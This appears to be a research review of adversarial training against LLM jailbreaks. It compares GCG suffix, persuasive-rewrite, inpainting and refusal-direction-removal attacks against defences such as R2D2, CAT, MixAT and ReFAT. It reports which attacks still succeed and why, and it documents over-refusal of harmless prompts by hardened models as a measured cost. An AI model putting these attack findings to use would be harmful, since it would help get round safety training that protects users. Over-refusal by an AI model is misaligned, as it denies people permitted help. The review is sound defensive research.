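- The task is linear regression. The prompt lists examples drawn from a normal distribution, and the model predicts a number for a new one.
- The attacker appends M extra examples and can shift each by a limited distance, on the order of √d.
- Neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt.
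- Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself is too hard to analyse.

The result is a loose upper bound on the error and does not predict it. In the full version of the bound, the part that never shrinks is four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and always answers zero. The theorem therefore shows how the guarantee depends on length, but not that the trained model is robust. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extended the analysis to training on shifted embeddings, but its theory still measures robustness against suffixes.

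Fu and colleagues trained five chat models (Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) on GCG suffixes at six lengths between 5 and 50 tokens. They then attacked each model with GCG, BEAST and three other suffix attacks at eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens. They collected ten answers for each of 100 behaviours and counted an attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of every attack by at least 30%, even when the attack suffixes were 120 tokens long.

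They also trained a larger model, Vicuna-13B. These are GCG's success rates against it, in per cent:

| Length of the test suffix (tokens) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Trained on 5-token suffixes | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 67 | 68 |
| Trained on 20-token suffixes | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

With a 5-token test, the two trained models look the same. At 120 tokens, the attack succeeds on 68% of behaviours against one model and 7% against the other. But the longest suffix is not always the hardest test. Against Llama-3-8B trained on 30-token suffixes, GCG succeeded on 11% of behaviours with 5 tokens and 1% with 120 tokens. A tester should try short suffixes as well as long ones.

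For GCG, attack success rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The pattern was less consistent for the other attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and 0.00 for GCQ, a greedy search, and neither was statistically significant. Each correlation uses 48 data points from only six trained models, so the points are not independent. A positive correlation also doesn't show that the square root is the right form, because the plain ratio M_test / M_train would also increase with M_test and decrease with M_train.

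Two of the attacks, AmpleGCG and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, almost never worked after the training. This AutoDAN is a suffix attack, unlike the template attack of the same name in HarmBench. AmpleGCG's failure may be weak evidence that the defence works, because Fu and colleagues used its published suffix generator without adapting it to their trained models.

### The same search in another position

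These claims are specific to suffixes. Howe and colleagues took Pythia models trained on GCG suffixes and ran GCG on them again, inserting the tokens 90% of the way through the text. The larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens went at the front of the text, no model size reliably resisted them. The front-of-text attack took a lot of compute, so that result comes from a single training seed, but it suggests that a model trained against GCG can still fail against it when only the position of the tokens changes.

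### Suffixes copied from another model

A low success rate is weak evidence that a model is robust if testers reused GCG suffixes optimised on an older model, as they may be tempted to do because running GCG against every new model is slow. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried them on 13 open models, subtracting the success rate of the plain request to isolate the suffix's effect. The average gain was close to zero for all six models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

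Suffix attacks can still succeed against these models despite this result. In HarmBench, GCG optimised a separate suffix for each behaviour directly on the target model and succeeded on about 30% of behaviours against both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues' suffixes gained only 4 points on average on the 13B version even when optimised directly on it, but each suffix had to work for all 25 requests at once. When Lan and colleagues reran R2D2's training, they also found that fresh GCG prompts worked far more often than replayed ones.

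The source model matters too. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, the better aligned of two models, worked on Qwen2.5 more often than the reverse. Testing a hardened model with suffixes copied from one that is easier to attack is therefore likely to understate the risk, though a copied suffix that works is still good evidence of a weakness.

### What a pass supports

"Resists GCG" can describe tests of very different strength. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG success rates for one model, Llama-2-7B, on one set of behaviours, and they range from 23.7% to 88%. Part of the spread probably comes from chance and part from the settings, which vary widely:

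| GCG test | Suffix tokens | Steps | Candidates per step | Candidates in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 20 | 500 | 512 | 256,000 |
| Fu and colleagues | 5 to 120 | 500 | 64 | 32,000 |
| Howe and colleagues | 10 | 128 | 128 | 16,384 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |

A claim should therefore include the settings. For Vicuna-13B trained on 20-token suffixes, GCG succeeded on at most 12 of 100 behaviours at any one suffix length when run directly on the trained model with 500 steps, 64 candidates per step and suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. An attacker who tried every length on each behaviour might do better. With 100 behaviours, chance could also shift the figure by about six points either way.

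The claim does not cover a stronger suffix attack. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model defended with circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful outputs inside the network, resisted standard 20-token GCG almost every time but often failed when the same search used a better objective.

Robustness to suffix attacks does not reliably extend to other families, even when the model is trained on longer suffixes. PAIR, a rewriting attack, succeeded on 84% of behaviours against the original Vicuna-7B, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. DeepInception, a role-play template, fell from 76% to 39% with 5-token training and to zero with 20 tokens or more. A developer could not have learned from suffix tests alone which of these two attacks would keep working.

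## What happens when the training attack is changed or mixed?

Most of the models described so far were trained on suffixes, so their results can't show whether suffixes are a poor choice or whether training on any single attack would leave similar gaps. *MIXAT*, by Dékány and colleagues, helps distinguish these possibilities by running the same tests on models trained against different attacks. R2D2 resisted GCG but was vulnerable to persuasive rewrites, while a version of Zephyr 7B trained on persuasive rewrites resisted those but was vulnerable to GCG. Against each model, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of behaviours. Training that combined rewrites with small numerical changes to the prompt reduced this to 15%.

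### The training methods

The methods differ mainly in N(x), the set of modified prompts used in training for each harmful request x. In R2D2, N(x) contains x followed by a GCG suffix. In PAP-AT (adversarial training on PAP prompts), a language model rewords each request using persuasion strategies drawn at random from a list of 40. These rewrites don't depend on the model being trained, so they take little compute to generate.

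CAT, or continuous adversarial training, leaves the words alone and shifts the embeddings. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, proposed it in 2024 as a cheaper substitute for GCG. For a harmful request x and a target string t, the training adds a small vector to each token's embedding and improves these vectors, written together as δ, with the update

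δ ← δ + η × sign(∇ log f(t | x + δ))

Here f is the model's probability for t and η is the step size. A limit ε on the size of the shifts keeps them small. Embeddings can change by any amount, so the gradient can move them directly, without the batches of candidate tokens that GCG has to try. Ten of these steps take 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps on one prompt. CAT then minimises an away loss and a toward loss much like R2D2's, plus a loss on ordinary conversations:

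log f(t | x + δ) − log f(t_refusal | x + δ)

Xhonneux and colleagues cut off both parts at fixed values so that neither grows too influential. They also tried R2D2's version of the away loss but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

MixAT applies the continuous changes to rewrites. Its set is

N_MixAT(x) = R(x) + B(0, ε) = { x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

R(x) is the set of rewrites of x, and B(0, ε) is the set of shifts no larger than ε. If ε is zero, only the rewrites remain, as in PAP-AT. If R(x) contains only x, the result is CAT. By default, MixAT starts from a rewrite half the time and from the plain request the other half.

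Dékány and colleagues also trained a version in which 10% of the harmful prompts carry a GCG suffix, 45% are rewrites and 45% are plain requests. They add continuous changes to all of these prompts. The GCG search runs for 100 steps in training and 500 in the test.

### Results on Zephyr

The test covers plain requests and six attacks. It uses the first 40 behaviours in the HarmBench test set that do not involve copyright, so each behaviour counts for 2.5 percentage points. All the rates are multiples of 2.5, which implies that they count behaviours rather than prompts, even for attacks that try several prompts on each behaviour, such as PAP, which tries ten.

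Success rates are in per cent. The first row is Zephyr without extra training, and the CAT row is the version Xhonneux and colleagues released.

| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 77.5 |
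| PAP-AT | 17.5 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 2.5 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT + GCG | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

If GCG were the only test, a developer would pick R2D2 over PAP-AT, since GCG broke R2D2 on none of the 40 behaviours and PAP-AT on 22. Testing with PAP, TAP and PAIR would reverse the choice, since their average success rate was 7.5% against PAP-AT and 29.2% against R2D2. Neither test would show that the two models have the same union rate. Testing with PAIR alone would favour R2D2, so even the choice of attack within the rewriting family can matter.

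CAT resists suffixes and templates well, but all three rewriting attacks succeed against it about 40% of the time. MixAT does much better on those three, and its main remaining weakness is GCG. Adding GCG prompts to the training reduced GCG's success from five behaviours to one. The union rate also fell, from six behaviours to three, but that change is small enough that it could be chance.

### The retest of R2D2

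These R2D2 results differ greatly from those in HarmBench. PAP and the templates do much better here, probably because this test counts behaviours and HarmBench counts prompts. But the difference in counting cannot explain why TAP and PAIR do much worse here than in HarmBench, where their success rates were 60.8% and 48.0%.

Other results suggest that the low rates for TAP and PAIR understate R2D2's weakness. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran PAIR against the same released model on 40 HarmBench behaviours, they reported a success rate of 60% in their results table but 40% in their text. On 40 harmful requests from XSTest, Dékány and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 87.5% of the time and TAP 62.5%. Even on the HarmBench behaviours, prompts that PAIR had written against the CAT model worked on R2D2 20% of the time, compared with 7.5% for PAIR run directly against R2D2. The difference is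 only five behaviours, but a direct search would normally do better than prompts written against another model.

The retest also suggests that R2D2 resists GCG partly because it refuses too much. It refused 66.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.2% for Zephyr. It also refused 70% of 40 simple harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote in the style of HarmBench. They found that R2D2 would refuse to tell a story when told to but agree when asked politely. Many of the harmful requests in its training were commands, so R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse some commands for their grammar as well as their content. This probably explains part of its resistance to GCG, since adding a suffix leaves the command unchanged.

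### What each ingredient contributes

Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT, varying the share of harmful prompts that started from a rewrite from zero to 100%. The 100% version is most usefully compared with PAP-AT, which uses the same rewrites and number of training steps but no continuous changes. Adding those changes reduced GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%, although the training included no suffixes. The templates' success rate fell from 57.5% to 10%, and the union rate from 77.5% to 12.5%. The model still refused about 6% of harmless XSTest prompts, so extra caution does not explain the gain.

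Adding rewrites to the training attack also helped. With continuous changes alone, PAP succeeded on 47.5% of behaviours and the union rate was 75%. Starting from a rewrite 10% of the time reduced these to 12.5% and 22.5%. Using rewrites more often helped less consistently, and GCG's success rate moved between 2.5% and 15% with no clear trend. Each setting has only one trained model, so small differences between settings may be noise.

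How the developer combines the two ingredients also makes a difference. A variant called DualAT trains on rewrites and continuous changes in separate batches, without applying both to the same prompt:

N_DualAT(x) = R(x) ∪ B(x, ε)

DualAT uses the union of the two sets, while MixAT uses their sum, which also contains shifted versions of the rewrites. MixAT had the lower union rate at eight of the nine mixing shares from 10% to 90%. At a mixing share of 20%, the union rate was 20% for MixAT and 72.5% for DualAT.

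Training also has to update the attacks as the model changes. Dékány and colleagues tested a static version of MixAT, in which they generated all the adversarial examples against the starting model before training. Its union rate was 25% on Zephyr, compared with 15% for standard MixAT, and 55% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 25%. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 30% of the time against the static version and 2.5% against the standard one, although neither had trained on PAIR.

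### Larger models

The same pattern appears on larger models, with some exceptions. Success rates are percentages on the same 40 behaviours, and the union covers all seven conditions.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 47.5 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
| | CAT | 7.5 | 30.0 | 47.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| | PAP-AT | 52.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 70.0 |
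| | MixAT | 22.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 70.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 30.0 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
| | PAP-AT | 67.5 | 10.0 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| | MixAT | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 70.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| | CAT | 12.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| | PAP-AT | 80.0 | 35.0 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| | MixAT | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

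PAP-AT left GCG about as successful as before on all three models. CAT also left PAIR about as successful as before on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, but on Qwen2.5 32B it reduced PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 65%.

PAP-AT did worst on the largest model, where TAP and PAIR still succeeded on at least 80% of behaviours. The training may have been too weak for a model of this size, since PAP itself still succeeded 35% of the time and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. These results therefore don't clearly show a failure to generalise from one rewriting attack to others. MixAT started from the same kind of rewrites and brought the success rates of PAP, TAP and PAIR close to zero.

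MixAT's union rate was 25% on Llama 3 8B and 52.5% on Mistral 7B, although the abstract of *MIXAT* gives a rate below 20%. GCG succeeded 40% of the time on Mistral 7B. Most of the tests used models compressed to 4 bits per parameter in both training and testing. Without that compression, the union rate for Zephyr rose from 15% to 22.5% with MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% with CAT.

### How far continuous training reaches

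Xhonneux and colleagues had claimed more for CAT than these results support. They concluded that robustness to shifted embeddings carries over to text attacks, citing GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Their evidence is good for GCG, whose success rate fell from 70% to 5% on Gemma 2B, from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral 7B, and from 25% to 5% on Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. AutoDAN's success rate also fell. But as they acknowledge, PAIR's stayed at 40% on Phi-3 Mini and fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral 7B. It fell much further on Zephyr, from 87.5% to 10%.

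They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG. They measured this on only a handful of versions of Gemma (about four, judging by the reported p-value of 0.0075), and did not include rewriting attacks.

CAPO, a variant of CAT, did better against PAIR. It uses the same kind of continuous changes but replaces CAT's losses with a loss that trains the model to prefer the refusal over the harmful answer. PAIR's success fell from 40% to zero on Phi-3 Mini. On Gemma 2B, the paper's results table gives 12.5% and its chart gives zero, compared with 15% for CAT. Resistance to other attacks therefore depends on more than the attack family used in training. As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned both models with the same kind of preference loss but no attacks, and GCG's success changed by at most 2.5 points.

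In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) later compared CAT with other defences on five models. They ran GCG and PAIR directly against every defended model, using 200 harmful prompts (100 for GCG on Qwen2.5 14B). These are the success rates in per cent before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 31.0 |
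| Llama 3 8B | 17.5 | 1.0 | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5 | 2.0 | 31.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0 | 6.5 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.0 | 1.0 | 27.0 | 3.5 |

On Llama 2, training that cut GCG's success by two thirds nearly tripled PAIR's, from 22 prompts to 62. The average over the six attacks in the test still fell, from 14.2% to 8.8%, so the average alone would not show PAIR's increase. That increase is too large to come from the choice of prompts alone, though PAIR's results also vary from run to run. When Dékány and colleagues ran it three times against the CAT version of Zephyr, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of behaviours. Xhonneux and colleagues found no such increase on Llama 2, where PAIR's success was zero after training.

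PAIR became less successful on the other four models, so Llama 2 looks like an exception. Still, CAT reduced GCG's success proportionally more than PAIR's on all five models.

The size of the drop depends heavily on who ran the test. In the *MIXAT* tests on Qwen2.5 14B, PAIR succeeded 82.5% of the time without CAT and 72.5% with it. In Coalson and Hong's tests, the rates were 27% and 3.5%. The two groups used different harmful requests and trained their own copies of the model, and neither investigated the gap. Comparing defences using PAIR scores from different papers is therefore risky.

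### What mixed training costs

The table gives estimated training costs for 7-billion-parameter models and two measures of how the training affects ordinary use. The H200 and A100 are data-centre GPUs.

| Training | Hardware and time | Estimated cost | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2% | 6.1 |
| R2D2 | 8 A100s, 16 h | $192 | 66.4% | 5.0 |
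| CAT | 2 A100s, 6 h 40 min | $20 | 49.2% | 5.6 |
| PAP-AT | 2 A100s, 2 h 50 min | $9 | 6.0% | 5.4 |
| MixAT | 2 A100s, 4 h | $11 | 26.0% | 5.4 |
| MixAT + GCG | 1 H200, 16 h | $80 | 43.6% | 5.5 |

Adding continuous changes to the rewrites costs about two dollars more. MixAT is cheaper than CAT because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. The GCG prompts make mixed training expensive. On a single H200, MixAT took about two hours without them and 16 with them, so they accounted for almost nine tenths of the cost, though they were only a tenth of the harmful prompts. For Qwen2.5 14B, they raised the cost from $30 to $243.

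By these estimates, CAT costs about a tenth as much as R2D2, a smaller saving than the compute comparison by Xhonneux and colleagues suggests. They write that their methods need at least 299 times less compute than R2D2, based on the number of passes through the model. They count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. This assumes that R2D2 attacks 32 harmful prompts in each training iteration, a figure they took from its public code, whereas the HarmBench paper describes eight.

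Over-refusal is a bigger problem than the table suggests. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, refused between 11.6% and 37.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. The larger models trained with MixAT refused more, at 60% for Llama 3 8B, 59.6% for Qwen2.5 14B and 52.8% for Qwen2.5 32B. Models trained with PAP-AT refused far fewer, between 8% and 28.4%, but were much easier to attack. MixAT also lowered the MT-Bench score of Qwen2.5 14B from 8.5 to 6.2, a much bigger drop than on Zephyr.

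Developers can adjust the trade-off between robustness and usefulness after MixAT training by scaling the LoRA matrices that store its changes to the model. Dékány and colleagues found that scaling these matrices down by up to half kept the Zephyr model fairly robust with little loss of usefulness, while scaling them up made it refuse too much.

### Does MixAT resist unseen attacks?

*MIXAT* claims that the method generalises to attacks not used in training. The paper classes four of the six attacks in its main test (PAP, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN) as rephrasing the request, and PAP was the attack used in training. The low success rates for PAIR and TAP are therefore evidence of transfer within the rephrasing family. GCG and the human templates better test transfer to other families, and their results are more mixed. MixAT cut the templates' success rate from 100% to 5% on Zephyr and from 82.5%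 to zero on Llama 3 8B. GCG's success rate also fell, but it remained the strongest attack on both models, and on Llama 3 it accounted for 22.5 points of the 25% union rate.

Two further checks in the paper provide less evidence than they seem to. Dékány and colleagues tested the Zephyr models on all 240 non-copyright behaviours in the HarmBench test set to see whether 40 had been enough. MixAT had a union rate of 6.7%, but they left out GCG, the attack to which it is most vulnerable, because running it would have taken six days on one A100 for each model. They also tried two attacks from outside the main suite, BEAST and I-FSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests being answered. On Llama 3, BEAST had a success rate of zero against MixAT and I-FSJ had 8%, but both had zero against CAT, which trains on no rewrites.

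*AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a defence on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, then tests it on these and on six further attacks labelled "zero-shot". Five of the six (PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt, GBDA and GCG-M) are white-box optimisation attacks, like GCG. The sixth, PAIR, is a rewriting attack. An average over all six would therefore mostly reflect transfer within the white-box optimisation family.

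*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tests MixAT's claim more strongly, with two attacks that *MIXAT* did not include. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that would plausibly come before a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues also trained models on inpainting prompts, both with and without continuous changes. They call the version with continuous changes DAT (distributional adversarial training). The success rates below are percentages against Llama 3 8B on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. The union also includes repeated plain requests.

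| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT + GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Inpainting prompts and continuous changes (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Of the two new attacks, MixAT defends well against Best-of-N but not inpainting. Best-of-N succeeds on almost every behaviour against the undefended model and on only 2% with MixAT, although CAT does just as well without rewrites. Inpainting still succeeds on 77% of behaviours, and on 75% for Qwen2.5 14B. Dékány and colleagues report union rates of 15% and 5% for these two models with the same kind of training. The gap comes almost entirely from adding inpainting to the suite.

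The model trained only on inpainting prompts has the opposite weakness. It resists inpainting fairly well, but Best-of-N succeeds against it on 88% of behaviours. Adding continuous changes fixed that, much as it did for PAP-AT.

DAT has the lowest union rate in the table, but it was trained on inpainting attacks, so its 32% on inpainting is not a held-out result. On Llama 3 8B, it did slightly worse than MixAT + GCG against PAIR, which neither model was trained on.

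## Why does robustness carry over to some attacks and not to others?

Training on suffixes protected R2D2 against average handwritten templates but hardly at all against TAP. Training on persuasive rewrites protected Zephyr against AutoDAN but much less against GCG. The reason for these differences affects how many attack families a tester needs to hold out. If training protects only against the kind of attack it used, a tester has to hold out every family separately. If all attacks work through one mechanism inside the model, training against that mechanism should protect against all of them, and testing with almost any held-out attack would show whether it had.

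The published results don't fully support either view. Much of the carry-over seems to come from models learning to refuse requests they can recognise as harmful, and some from refusing too much. Training on a model's internal states narrows the gap between attack families, but attacks that rewrite the request are usually the ones that still get through.

### Overlap between the attacks

Requests with a suffix and reworded requests are sets of prompts that barely overlap, so robustness to every possible suffix would not guarantee robustness to rewrites. The lack of overlap would also explain why Howe and colleagues' suffix-trained models failed when the same search put its tokens at the start of the text.

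But the experiments found more carry-over than overlap alone would explain. CAT trains on shifted embeddings of the plain request and never appends a token, yet it cut GCG's success rate against Zephyr from 85% to 5%. Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B only on suffixes, and when those had 20 tokens or more, a role-play template stopped working on the model. Overlap doesn't ensure robustness either. When Lan and colleagues reran R2D2's training, fresh GCG prompts, the same type of attack used in training, succeeded on 61.3% of behaviours. The sets limit what training can guarantee, but they don't determine which other prompts a trained network will treat as similar.

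### A surface cue

R2D2 may have learned to refuse any prompt that contains a strange string. The best evidence is that adding a GCG suffix to contextual requests made it refuse them more often.

A suffix cue can't explain why R2D2 also became much better at refusing prompts without a suffix. Plain requests for standard behaviours succeeded 83% of the time on Zephyr and 1% on R2D2. Handwritten templates, which are ordinary English, also lost most of their success. R2D2 could also be reacting to the grammatical form of a request, since it tends to refuse harmless commands. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for a suffix cue directly by attaching optimised suffixes to harmless requests and counting the refusals.

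### The wording of the request

A third possibility is that suffix training teaches a model to refuse a request only when it appears in its original words. Attacks that leave those words in the prompt would then fail, and attacks that replace them would succeed.

HarmBench allows a rough check. It does not sort its attacks this way, so the grouping below is inferred from the short descriptions in its appendix. AutoDAN's placement is the least certain because its description covers only the handwritten prompts that the search evolves.

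| What happens to the request's words | Attacks | Relative fall in success, Zephyr to R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with a string added | Seven suffix attacks | 91–100% |
| Kept, inside a longer text | Human templates, AutoDAN | 77–79% |
| Kept, nothing added | Plain requests | 78% |
| Replaced | PAP, PAIR, TAP, transferred TAP, stochastic few-shot | 9–30% |
| Replaced | Zero-shot | 88% |

Fifteen of the sixteen results behind this table fit the explanation. The exception is the zero-shot attack, which uses no feedback from the target. Its success rate fell from 60.0% to 7.2%.

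The new wording in zero-shot prompts probably does little to hide the harmful request. On Zephyr, these prompts did slightly worse than plain requests, which succeeded 65.8% of the time. On standard behaviours, success rates fell almost identically from Zephyr to R2D2, from 79.3% to 1.6% for zero-shot prompts and from 83.0% to 1.0% for plain requests. The transferred TAP prompts also had no feedback from R2D2, but TAP had searched for prompts that worked on GPT-4, which refuses many harmful requests. So whether robustness carries over may depend on how openly a prompt asks for something harmful, and its wording is only a rough guide to that. This is a guess, because HarmBench doesn't measure openness.

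The evidence from other experiments is mixed. The CAT version of Zephyr fits the explanation, because it resisted suffixes and templates far better than it resisted rewrites. Templates keep the request intact, but in the *MIXAT* retest at least one human template worked on 45% of behaviours against R2D2. Training on reworded requests doesn't protect against every rewording. Hu and colleagues' inpainting attack succeeded on 77% of behaviours against a Llama 3 model trained on persuasive rewrites and GCG.

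### More refusals of everything

A model that refuses more of everything will resist more attacks, including ones it never trained on. *AttentionSwitch* reports an extreme case, a baseline of five models fine-tuned on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. These models rejected 96.1% of attack prompts on average, almost the same as the paper's own defence, so the rejection rate alone would not distinguish the two. But they gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 97.7% under the paper's defence.

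General caution partly explains the robustness of R2D2 and CAT, which both refuse many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. But it can't explain why one attack loses nearly all its success and another loses very little. Coalson and Hong found that after CAT, Llama 2 7B answered only 20% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 72%, yet PAIR's success against it nearly tripled.

HarmBench had no control for ordinary refusal training, but Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, ran one. They fine-tuned copies of three chat models to refuse plain harmful requests, and trained other copies with R2D2's procedure. These are the success rates on Mistral 7B, in per cent, averaged over three judges:

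| Training of Mistral 7B | Plain request | Human templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 63.5 |
| Refusal training, no attacks | 13.5 | 15.3 | 43.4 | 57.5 |
| R2D2 | 5.6 | 19.2 | 39.5 | 22.7 |

Refusal training alone produced all of the improvement against templates and most of it against PAIR. This supports the suspicion that much of R2D2's apparent transfer in HarmBench came simply from learning to refuse. R2D2's suffixes made a large further difference against GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN's success rate was 77.4% with no extra training, 50.1% with refusal training and 27.4% with R2D2, which suggests that suffix training does carry over to some attacks.

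Llama 3 8B showed the opposite pattern. R2D2 trains against GCG's suffixes, yet it lowered GCG's success only from 27.1% to 22.5%, while the success of PAIR, which rewrites the request, fell from 29.9% to 19.4%. None of the explanations based on overlap, a suffix cue or the request's wording would predict this. The training barely worked against GCG, so this is a weak test of transfer, but it is a reason not to generalise from Zephyr to every model.

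### A shared refusal signal

Some researchers think robustness carries over because attacks that look very different all weaken the same internal signal that normally triggers a refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this signal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its residual stream, the vector of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. They then computed

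r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

at every layer, and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. From these candidates they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. This is the refusal direction. To test whether it causes refusals, they changed the activations x in two ways:

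Removal: x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

Addition: x′ = x + r

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and r̂ · x measures how far x extends in that direction. Removing the direction at every layer caused models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions to start carrying them out. Adding it at one layer caused models to refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

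Arditi and colleagues then studied one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful instructions. A random suffix left the refusal direction strongly active, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions. They traced the effect to the eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself. Arditi and colleagues caution that one model and one suffix cannot give a full account. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

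Yu and colleagues extended the analysis to GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human templates on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For the prompts that had worked, they compared the model's activations before and after each attack. All four attacks shifted the activations away from the refusal direction, far more than expected by chance. When they reset the activations along that direction to their average value on the original harmful requests, nearly all of the attacks stopped working.

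This is good evidence that the refusal direction matters, but weaker evidence that the attacks share a mechanism. Yu and colleagues analysed only successful prompts, and a model that isn't refusing should have a weak refusal signal whichever attack was used. Restoring the signal may also block an attack that works by a different mechanism, since Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests.

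### Training on internal states

If all attacks weaken the same signal, a developer could interfere with the model's internal states during training instead of using the attacks themselves. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for small changes to the residual stream that make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite them. CAT does the same but changes only the input embeddings.

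Instead of running a search, Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the activations on a share of the harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. Training changes the model, so ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Each step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT and CAT. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations. They tested this by comparing the removal with 99 random changes, but the comparison is weak because a random change to thousands of numbers will rarely affect refusal much.

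ReFAT's training prompts contain no jailbreaks, so all four published attacks in the test count as held out. The last column shows the results of removing the refusal direction, which is the attack ReFAT trains against. Success rates are in per cent.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
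| | CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
| | LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| | CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
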